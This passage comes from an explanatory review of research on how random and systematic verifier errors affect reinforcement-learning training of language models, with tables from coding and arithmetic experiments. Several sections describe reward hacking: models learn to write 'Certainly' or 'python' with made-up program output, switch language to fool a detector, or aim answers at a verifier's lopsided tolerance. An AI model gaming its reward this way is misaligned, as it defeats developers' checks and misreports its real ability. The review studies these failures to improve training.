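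dp/dt = η × J × [p(1 − p)]² / σ

Here μ = FP + J × p is the average reward, as before, and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) is the spread in the rewards. The chance of a right answer changes at a rate proportional to J. The change is slow when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and a larger spread slows it further.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p tends to rise or fall. p climbs towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is 0, p only drifts at random with the samples drawn. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", because any positive J moves p towards 1 and only the time it takes differs.

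They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time. The equation gives the same result for a prompt the model solves half the time, if the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 25%. At a 10% success rate, however, learning with the same verifier is about three times slower than with a perfect one, because false positives increase the spread of the rewards.

With more than one mode of each kind, learning also depends on how concentrated the answers are. The rate of learning is multiplied by the sum of the squared shares of the right modes plus the same sum for the wrong modes. One mode of each kind gives 1 + 1 = 2. Two equally common right modes and four equally common wrong ones give 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so learning is 2.7 times slower. As training proceeds, the most common right mode displaces the other right ones, while the wrong modes become more equally common. This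 happens even with a perfect verifier, and it matches the loss of variety that Li and colleagues found in their simulations.

The model leaves a lot out. It treats each prompt separately, assumes small steps, and needs some right answers to begin with.

### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems, sampled eight programs for each, and checked them with tests. They then randomly flipped the verdicts on individual programs at chosen rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

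The last column below uses the equation to calculate the initial speed of learning, relative to learning with a perfect verifier, if every problem had a success rate of 12.8%.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Predicted starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
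| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, and the model still improved when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. The size of the changes fits less well. With a J of −0.1, accuracy should have fallen slowly, by perhaps half a point, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer programs that hit the length limit and automatically score 0, which would lower J further. If so, J changed during training, and a verifier slightly worse than chance can do far more damage than the formula implies.

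False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one whose verifier made only false negatives ended 1.3 points higher. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theory of late training, but that theory implies that false negatives should do more harm at that stage. It predicts that once the model is nearly always right, its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them. Making the error 100 times smaller would take about 100 times as long with false negatives, compared with 10 times as long without them.

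The standard deviation in the equation explains the result better. At a 12.8% success rate, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44. One that rejects 70% of right programs produces mostly zeros, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Because the equation divides by the standard deviation, it predicts training 2.3 times faster with the second verifier. The two verifiers would be equally good at a 50% success rate, and above that false negatives would slow training more than false positives. So the finding probably applies to hard problems, and it may reverse on easy ones.

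False negatives have another drawback that the equation omits. With eight programs per group and a success rate of 12.8%, the verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs rewards none in about 73% of groups, and those groups produce no update. That may be why this setting gained only 3.2 points while the one with a J of 0.7 gained 5.8, although their predicted speeds are the same.

### When a delay becomes a loss

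Rad and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising under every positive J, and they say that two passes through the data are too few to determine its final level. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training with a noisy verifier eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one. Even if longer training would close the gap, a developer who can run only 1,410 steps would finish 2.2 points lower with a J of 0.7 than with a perfect verifier.

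A KL penalty can make the accuracy lost to random errors permanent, even with unlimited training. As shown earlier, the best possible model under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Random errors shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J. Training can therefore multiply the odds of a right answer by at most exp(J/β), rather than exp(1/β).

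Suppose the model starts at a 20% success rate, which is odds of 1 to 4, and β is 0.2. A perfect verifier multiplies the odds by exp(5), about 148, and the success rate ends at 97%. With a J of 0.5, the factor is exp(2.5), about 12, and the success rate ends at 75%, because the reward has half the effect while the penalty is unchanged. Rad and colleagues derive a similar resting point for GRPO and show that it moves towards the reference model's success rate as J approaches 0.

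How much this matters in practice depends on β. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.001, a penalty so weak that even a J of 0.1 would allow nearly perfect accuracy in this calculation. Rad and colleagues used no penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the losses in their runs.

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the language model. In the simplified model, small steps let errors average out before they do much harm. Without clipping, a few unlucky groups could make a rare right answer so unlikely that later groups never contain it. The verifier would then have nothing to reward, and more training would not help. Small groups increase this risk, because chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of answers. Rad and colleagues kept clipping on throughout, so they did not test this prediction.

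Clipping also makes the formula for J less exact, because it limits increases and decreases in probability at different points. The update from a wrong verdict is therefore not the exact opposite of the right update, and the two do not fully cancel.

### Ten percent of what?

Two verifiers that both err 10% of the time can have quite different effects. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. The model wrote a group of 16 programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of the problem's three tests that it passed. In some runs, they reversed all the results in a random 10% of groups. In others, they reversed each program's results separately with a 10% chance. They also tried reversing one test's results for the whole group and reversing single test results. The table gives the final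 score on 90 validation problems, which is roughly the share of tests passed.

| What they reversed, with a 10% chance | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results of one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test result of one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

In the simplest case, where every program gets a score from its tests, reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability q, the expected advantage is (1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A. When q is 10%, the model takes an average of nine steps in the right direction for each wrong one, and the relative sizes of the advantages stay correct.

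Reversing the rewards of single programs distorts the comparison within the group, and more so as the model improves. If all 16 programs are right, reversing the whole group gives 16 zeros and no update. Reversing programs one at a time gives at least one of them a wrong score in 81% of such groups. If exactly one score is wrong, that program gets an advantage of −3.87, although it is as good as the other 15. Real verifiers are more likely to misjudge single programs than to reverse a whole group. But most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

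Most of Plesner and colleagues' evidence for tolerance comes from the milder kind of error, reversals of whole groups. Their most thorough test used three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each error rate. Each score below is the average of the runs' best scores. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups reversed | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
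| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 |

Scoring each run by its best result is generous because it ignores any later decline. At two fixed times late in training, the average score was still within 1 point of clean training for error rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%. However, the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim that 20% is safe.

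With 40% of groups reversed, the model solved 75.6% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 81.4% after clean training, but pass@16 was 89.4% in both cases. The model could still find the right programs but wrote them less reliably, as we would expect if the reversals had only slowed training.

The model gained 11 points at a 50% error rate, although J was 0 and the theory predicts no gain there. It could still learn to present its program correctly, because Plesner and colleagues never reversed the penalty of 0.25 for leaving out a properly marked block of code. That would raise the score, since an unreadable program passes no tests. Better formatting may also explain part of the gain at every other error rate.

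They also varied false positives and false negatives separately, in 25 combinations, but this can't test whether false positives are worse, because their code applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. A false-positive error alone made every program in the group pass, and a false-negative error alone made every program fail. Either way, apart from the formatting penalty, all the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing from the group.

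### Wrong verdicts and wrong labels

In some experiments with mathematics problems, training tolerated much more error. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed 40% of the reward function's verdicts while training Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% after training with correct verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reversals applied to whole questions, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% reversed. They also report that added errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in runs by El Mansouri and colleagues.

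Other studies corrupt the answer key instead. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science. If 70% of verdicts were reversed, J would be −0.4 and the model should get worse. But a wrong label usually does less harm than a reversed verdict. If the key lists 112 for the baker's sum and the model never writes 112, every answer scores 0 and the prompt produces no update. The developer loses that training problem, but the model doesn't learn anything false from it.

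*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) bases its analysis on the point that a label can influence training only if the model sometimes produces a matching answer. A key that lists 84 is therefore more dangerous than one that lists 112, because leaving out the sale is a natural mistake that gives 84. Training would reward that mistake every time the prompt came up. A 70% error rate in the key may be less harmful than a 40% error rate in the verdicts, as long as the wrong labels are answers the model rarely produces.

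Tolerance for random error also depends on the model and the task. In the same experiments on weak supervision, Llama models deteriorated when 50% of labels were corrupted, and so did Qwen on problems about graphs (networks of connected points). On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the answer key. If so, a high training reward does not show that the model has learned to solve problems.

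Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, disagree that moderate error is harmless. They found measurable losses in mathematics with 20% to 30% noisy labels, and no safe level of noise. The model's average answer on AIME also shrank from 1,343 tokens with clean data to 932 when every label was wrong. With 10% noise, it was 76 tokens shorter than with clean data.

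| Study | Model and task | Errors added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of verdicts reversed | 72% instead of 75% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, code | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 18.6% instead of 20.8% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, code | 30% of groups reversed | 0.880 instead of 0.900 |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen, mathematics and science | Up to 70% of labels corrupted | Tolerated |
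| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen, graph problems | 50% of labels corrupted | Worse than clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | 20% to 30% of labels noisy | Measurable loss |

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. One group of researchers calls a loss of 2 or 3 points "measurable", while another calls it "close to the clean baseline". Plesner and colleagues' 95% interval allows for a loss of that size even at a 20% error rate. The errors also differ in how long they last. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could cancel out over several passes through the data, whereas an error in an answer key stays the same on every pass.

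### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, it should be possible to undo the average effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction reverses the earlier relation E[r | r*] = FP + J × r*. Subtracting FP and dividing by J gives a corrected reward whose average equals the true one:

r_corrected = (r − FP) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. An accepted answer now earns (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, about 1.286, and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.1) / 0.7, about −0.143. The verifier accepts a right answer 80% of the time, so a right answer averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong answer averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

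The correction requires both error rates and a J above 0. It also magnifies random variation, because the difference in reward between an accepted and a rejected answer grows from 1 to 1/J, which is 10 when J is 0.1. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong error rates, the method still worked if the rates were too low, but results got worse if they were too high.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by FN and the update for a rejected answer by FN − 1. In the same example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, training therefore applies no direct update to right answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, right answers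 become more likely as a result.

Neither correction works if a developer adds it to standard GRPO without other changes. The corrected rewards are the original ones shifted by one constant and scaled by another. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shift, and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the scaling, so the advantages are the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore replace each group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing scale.

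This makes it hard to say what their backward correction corrects. They still subtract the average of the other answers in the group, so the shift by FP cancels. What remains is the ordinary noisy reward multiplied by 1/J, without GRPO's usual division. That is the same as a higher learning rate combined with a different normalization, and a developer could get both without knowing any error rates. (If J changes during training, the multiplier changes with it, which a fixed learning rate would not do.)

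The forward correction's weight is just the reward minus a fixed number, 1 − FN. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, although it can matter with small batches and clipping. It also means that a group still produces an update when the verifier rejects every answer, because each answer gets a weight of −0.8. Nie and colleagues got large gains by penalizing all the answers in failed groups, without any correction for noise.

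Cai and colleagues report that with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, both corrections improved the average over six mathematics tests, bringing it close to that of clean training. They then tried the forward correction with a real rule checker. To estimate the checker's false-negative rate, they sent a random tenth of its rejected answers to TinyV for rechecking at each step. Suppose the rule checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 it rechecks. That implies about 100 false negatives among the 600, and a false-negative rate of 100 / (400 + 100), or 20%. The estimate assumes that the rule checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right.

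| Model | Rule checker | With rechecking | With rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction improved on the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking alone made three of the four models worse, which is surprising because it should raise J. This is possibly because rechecking only some of the rejected answers can give two equivalent answers in the same group different scores. Average pass@8 fell slightly for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by about a point for the Llama model.

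Noisy rewards also damaged skills unrelated to the training problems. After uncorrected noisy training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 55.0% to 33.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a sentence. After training with the forward correction, it scored 61.3% and 56.1%, slightly above where it began. A verifier that only slowed learning should not cause losses like these. Since the corrections mostly change the normalization and step size, the harm may have come from how GRPO handled the noisy rewards rather than from the missing information.

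Other changes to the algorithm have helped less. Zhu and Kang tested several existing improvements to GRPO with 50% noise. None gained more than 2% over ordinary GRPO on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

A verifier that grades at random has a J of 0, so training with it should not improve a model. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from true rewards. Llama and OLMo models, however, mostly did not benefit from such rewards.

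The researchers' explanation starts with clipping, which holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it, but with clipping, training tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes computer code in its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are more accurate when it does. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with uninformative rewards. A model without a useful habit like this would not benefit from such rewards.

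The experiments by Chen and colleagues support only the first half of this account, because the loss of variety under clipping did not in itself improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues link the gains to the strength of the starting model instead. Strength might matter because it limits how far chance can push the model towards wrong answers. If seven of eight answers are right, random rewards can favour wrong answers only through the score of the single wrong one. If four are right, chance can push the model further in the wrong direction. Across many groups, the net push towards right answers has a standard deviation of about 1.0 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Its average is zero in both, so strength can explain why random rewards do little harm to a good model, but not why they help it.

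A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, true rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 questions, but weaker evidence that memory caused the whole gain, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. For example, writing code may help less with them. Chen and colleagues also argue that random rewards can help without contamination.

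Some of the gain may also come from learning to present answers properly. The starting score on MATH-500 depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.7% in Yu and colleagues' experiments and 47.5% in Cai and colleagues' experiments. A model that starts low because of its prompt or formatting can gain 15 points without getting better at mathematics.

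Lv and colleagues found something similar without using random rewards. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First, I need to", whether or not its answers were right. The model's best score was above 70%, close to the 75% it reached when its answers were graded correctly. Such a reward is informative about correctness only to the extent that the phrases are connected with good reasoning. The model must already have been able to solve most of these problems, and the training brought out a way of working that let it do so.

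This changes how to interpret the run with 40% of verdicts reversed. It scored 72%, only 3 points below clean training, against a total gain of about 70 points. But if rewarding phrases is enough to get past 70%, correct verdicts add fewer than 5 points, and the run lost most of that contribution. The experiment shows that noisy rewards can bring out abilities a Qwen model already has, but it is little evidence of how well they would teach it new ones.

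The same doubt applies to other studies that use Qwen models and MATH-500, including part of the evidence for the corrections by Cai and colleagues. A run with random rewards on the same model and test would show how much of the gain depends on grading. Rad and colleagues included such a run when they trained a Qwen model on programming problems. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for perfect verdicts, so most of the gain depended on the verdicts. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how random error affects training, and in it a J of 0.7 reduced the gain by more than a quarter.

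## When do errors with a pattern stall or ruin training?

Many real verifier errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the question or the answer, such as wording, format or distance from the right value. A checker that accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 will do so every time, and a test suite without odd numbers will always pass a program that fails only on odd numbers. Random errors affect all wrong answers equally, so a model can't get more reward from them by changing how it answers. When errors are systematic, the model can learn to produce or avoid the property that triggers them, so the verifier's error rate can change greatly during training.

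### A perfect verifier with one fault

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect verifier and added one fault at a time. The model had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Because a program can compute the answer, they could track the true reward throughout training alongside the reward from the faulty verifier. The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates new ones on demand. Each training step used 64 problems with four answers each, and the main runs lasted 500 steps.

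The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems in a single attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
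| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, so accuracy lagged behind that of clean training but ended up close to it. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a certain formula marker, the models stopped using the marker, and the verifier then graded their answers correctly. For OLMo3-7B, this fault did far less harm than randomly rejecting half of the correct answers, because a model can't avoid random rejections.

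Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Its false-negative rate was close to 100% at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then learned to do the sums. If a verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, however, the model can't avoid rejection by changing how it writes its answers, and it learns nothing about that category.

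When the verifier accepted near-misses, accuracy rose but plateaued well below the result of clean training. With a tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the answer is 79.637. The models soon learned to get that close. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so most groups of four had identical rewards and produced no update. Widening the tolerance to 100% lowered final accuracy by only 2 to 4 points.

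The word "Certainly" also caused a plateau. The models learned to open with it, which guaranteed the reward, so improving their mostly correct arithmetic did not increase the reward.

The word "python" caused a collapse, meaning that accuracy fell during training. The models wrote a short program instead of just adding the word to their usual working. They had no way of running the program, and they made up its output. In one example, the model answered the sum above with −33.054.

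To see how this habit can take over, suppose that three answers in a group of four use ordinary arithmetic and are wrong, and the fourth is also wrong but contains "python". The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Early in training, ordinary arithmetic is right only about a fifth of the time, while writing "python" always earns the reward. Once all four answers contain the word, every advantage is zero, and nothing pushes the model back towards arithmetic.

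A plateau is easier to recover from than a collapse. After training with "Certainly", Qwen still solved 90.0% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% after clean training. After training with "python", it solved 4.0%.

However, the plateaus reflect less learning than the scores in the table would imply. The untrained Qwen model solved 53.3% of problems when Egashira and colleagues lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. So a large part of the rise from 20.6% may come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic. Measured from 53.3%, the gains at the 64.3% and 69.2% plateaus are only a third to a half of the gain from clean training.

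### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" are equally irrelevant to whether an answer is right, but they bring different habits with them. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t, such as a word or phrase, as

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would receive with a perfect verifier. In the baker's group, each of the three right answers has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the five wrong ones has −0.77. If a phrase appears in two right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (2 × 1.29 − 0.77) / 3, or about +0.60. If it appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about −0.26.

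They tested this measure on three-token phrases. They sampled 10,240 answers from OLMo3-7B before training and picked about 60 phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the answers, half with a positive conditional advantage and half with a negative one. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any answer that contained the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

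| Phrase that earns the reward | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. They occur in good answers, so they spread as the model improves, and eventually the phrase alone is enough to get the reward. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but did little harm if they were rare. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared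 during training.

Gupta and Joshi write that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. These four runs don't fit that description, because both phrases with a positive product ended well below "let me verify", whose product is slightly negative. Considering the two quantities separately is better.

The average error rate would not have predicted the collapse. OLMo3-7B got about 84% of its answers wrong at the start, and "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of all answers, so the verifier accepted at most about 15% of the wrong ones. It never rejected a right answer, so J was at least about 0.85. Random errors at that rate would have delayed training only briefly. Training with a verifier that accepted a random 50% of wrong answers (J = 0.5) still produced a model with 87.4% accuracy.

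A rare phrase can disappear during training even when every answer containing it is rewarded, probably because right answers at first receive more of the rewards than wrong answers containing the phrase. About 16% of OLMo's answers were right before training, so at most 27% of the rewards could have gone to wrong answers containing "let me verify". For "reason step by", the limit is 44%. Training changes patterns that many answers share, so if most rewards go to right answers that don't use a phrase, the phrase can become less common.

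Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for when wrong answers take over. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The model's true accuracy is then p(1 − q), provided the verifier accepts every right answer. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward improves but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%. They prove that q grows whenever

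(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Each s is the direction of weight change that most quickly raises the probability of one kind of answer. G stands for right answers, H for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and N for rejected answers. The first term is positive if a change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over right ones. The second term is never negative and increases with q. Training reinforces wrongly accepted answers more strongly when they are more common, which helps explain why their initial frequency matters. The proof assumes very small training steps, and the directions change as the model learns, so the condition describes one moment in training, not the final result.

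Conditional advantage is also hard to use for prediction. Calculating it requires trusted judgments of a sample of answers, and someone must already suspect which feature the verifier rewards. Egashira and colleagues trained only one model per phrase, and 18 of these runs hit a time limit before the planned 300 steps. They also found that single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases.

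### When the same fault has a different effect

The direction of a verifier's errors can matter more than their number. Egashira and colleagues changed a verifier to accept near-misses on only one side of the right value instead of both. This verifier made strictly fewer errors, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. With a tolerance on both sides, the safest target is the right value, because it lies in the middle of the accepted range. If the right value is 79.6 and the verifier accepts only 79.6 to 87.6, a model that can't calculate exactly does better by aiming for about 83.6, so training teaches it to overestimate.

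The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so the fault that ruined the other two models did not affect it. But under most tolerances for near-misses, its accuracy collapsed instead of levelling off. Even accepting answers within 0.01% of the right value left it on a plateau. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

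A verifier fault does less damage when it occurs less consistently. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not learn to include "python" at all. One explanation is that a trick that earns a reward half the time is useful only while a model's real attempts succeed less than half the time, and training on correctly verified answers soon takes a model past that point.

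Real verifiers usually have several faults, which can interact in surprising ways. Egashira and colleagues combined the reward for "Certainly" with the rejection of English answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, so it rarely wrote "Certainly" and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

These experiments use artificial faults and a single narrow task, and most use models with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters. However, the main outcomes were the same with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with OLMo3-32B, though that model trained for only 250 steps. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a systematic fault can cause a plateau or a collapse, but experiments with chosen faults can't show how often the faults of real verifiers do so.

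Some evidence comes from real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that training collapsed in several studies that used language models as judges, after the models being trained learned to produce answers that the judges wrongly accepted.

### How much trusted grading is enough?

Occasional use of a perfect verifier can fix a plateau or a collapse, but training longer does not reliably do so. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier once every ten steps, the plateaus became delays. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the perfect verifier every second step, so it was still needed for half of all steps.

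In most cases the models kept the rewarded word and combined it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so training steps that used it produced no updates, and the models learned only from steps that used the perfect verifier. A fault that makes a verifier accept every answer is therefore surprisingly harmless, as long as another source provides correct rewards.

Moya and colleagues offer a more targeted alternative, in which a trusted grader audits some of the accepted answers. A correction based on the audit makes wrongly accepted answers less likely and right ones more likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward. They report that this method reversed a fall in a language model's accuracy.

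### Wrong answer keys

Some errors have a pattern, but the model can't learn a trick from them that works on every question. If the answer key lists 84 for the baker's sum, training rewards the model for leaving out the sale, but leaving out a step won't earn reward on other problems unless their keys contain the same mistake.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang built answer keys from a model's own mistakes. They started with answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that earlier researchers had used as wrong labels, and removed the 16.4% that were actually right, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. The earlier researchers had concluded that models could learn almost as well from wrong labels, but their labels had included those correct answers.

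Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys grew. The average over five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Even with all the keys wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did slightly better in a single attempt than before training. But with several attempts per problem, it did up to 6.1 points worse than before, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

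This result is milder than the theory of random errors predicts. When every key is wrong, the verifier rejects all the right answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative on every problem and accuracy should collapse. It probably didn't because different problems reward different mistakes, so the only behavior rewarded across problems is writing a complete solution and putting the answer in a box. A reward for the box alone matched the wrong keys or beat them by up to 5.6 points, which suggests that the model learned little else of value from the wrong keys.

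Zhu and Kang say the model exploited its own flawed habits, since it earned an average reward 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. Gupta and Joshi instead list wrong keys among the errors a model can't exploit. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model collects rewards by repeating mistakes it already tended to make but doesn't discover a shortcut it can apply everywhere.

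Random answer keys did more damage than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answers, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model. This seems to conflict with the argument that a wrong key is harmless if the model never writes the matching answer. The argument may still be correct, because the model may occasionally match a random key by chance. If one answer in a group of 16 does so, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and it is more likely to come from a wild guess than from careful working. Such matches are rare, but they may account for nearly all the updates. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

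They also tested real annotation errors by correcting the faulty keys in the sample of database-query tasks mentioned earlier. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original keys than after training on the corrected ones. The errors were natural and the models were large, which addresses two common objections to work in this area.

### Leaky unit tests

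Natural errors in unit tests did far less harm in an experiment by Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained models on 250 problems from MBPP, grading some runs with the original tests (about three per problem) and others with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem, and kept everything else the same. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds and 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang fixed the main analyses before seeing the results, which is unusual in this field.

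The original tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 points because they accepted programs that failed the extra tests. But on 292 new problems, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The data rule out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The results were broadly the same for two other models of similar size.

About 15% of the programs accepted during training failed the extra tests, as did a similar share of the untrained model's accepted programs, and nearly half of those failing programs were actually wrong. These failures were concentrated in a minority of problems. On problems where the untrained model had already produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the remaining problems. Sixteen trial programs per problem were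 enough to identify most of the weak test suites before training began.

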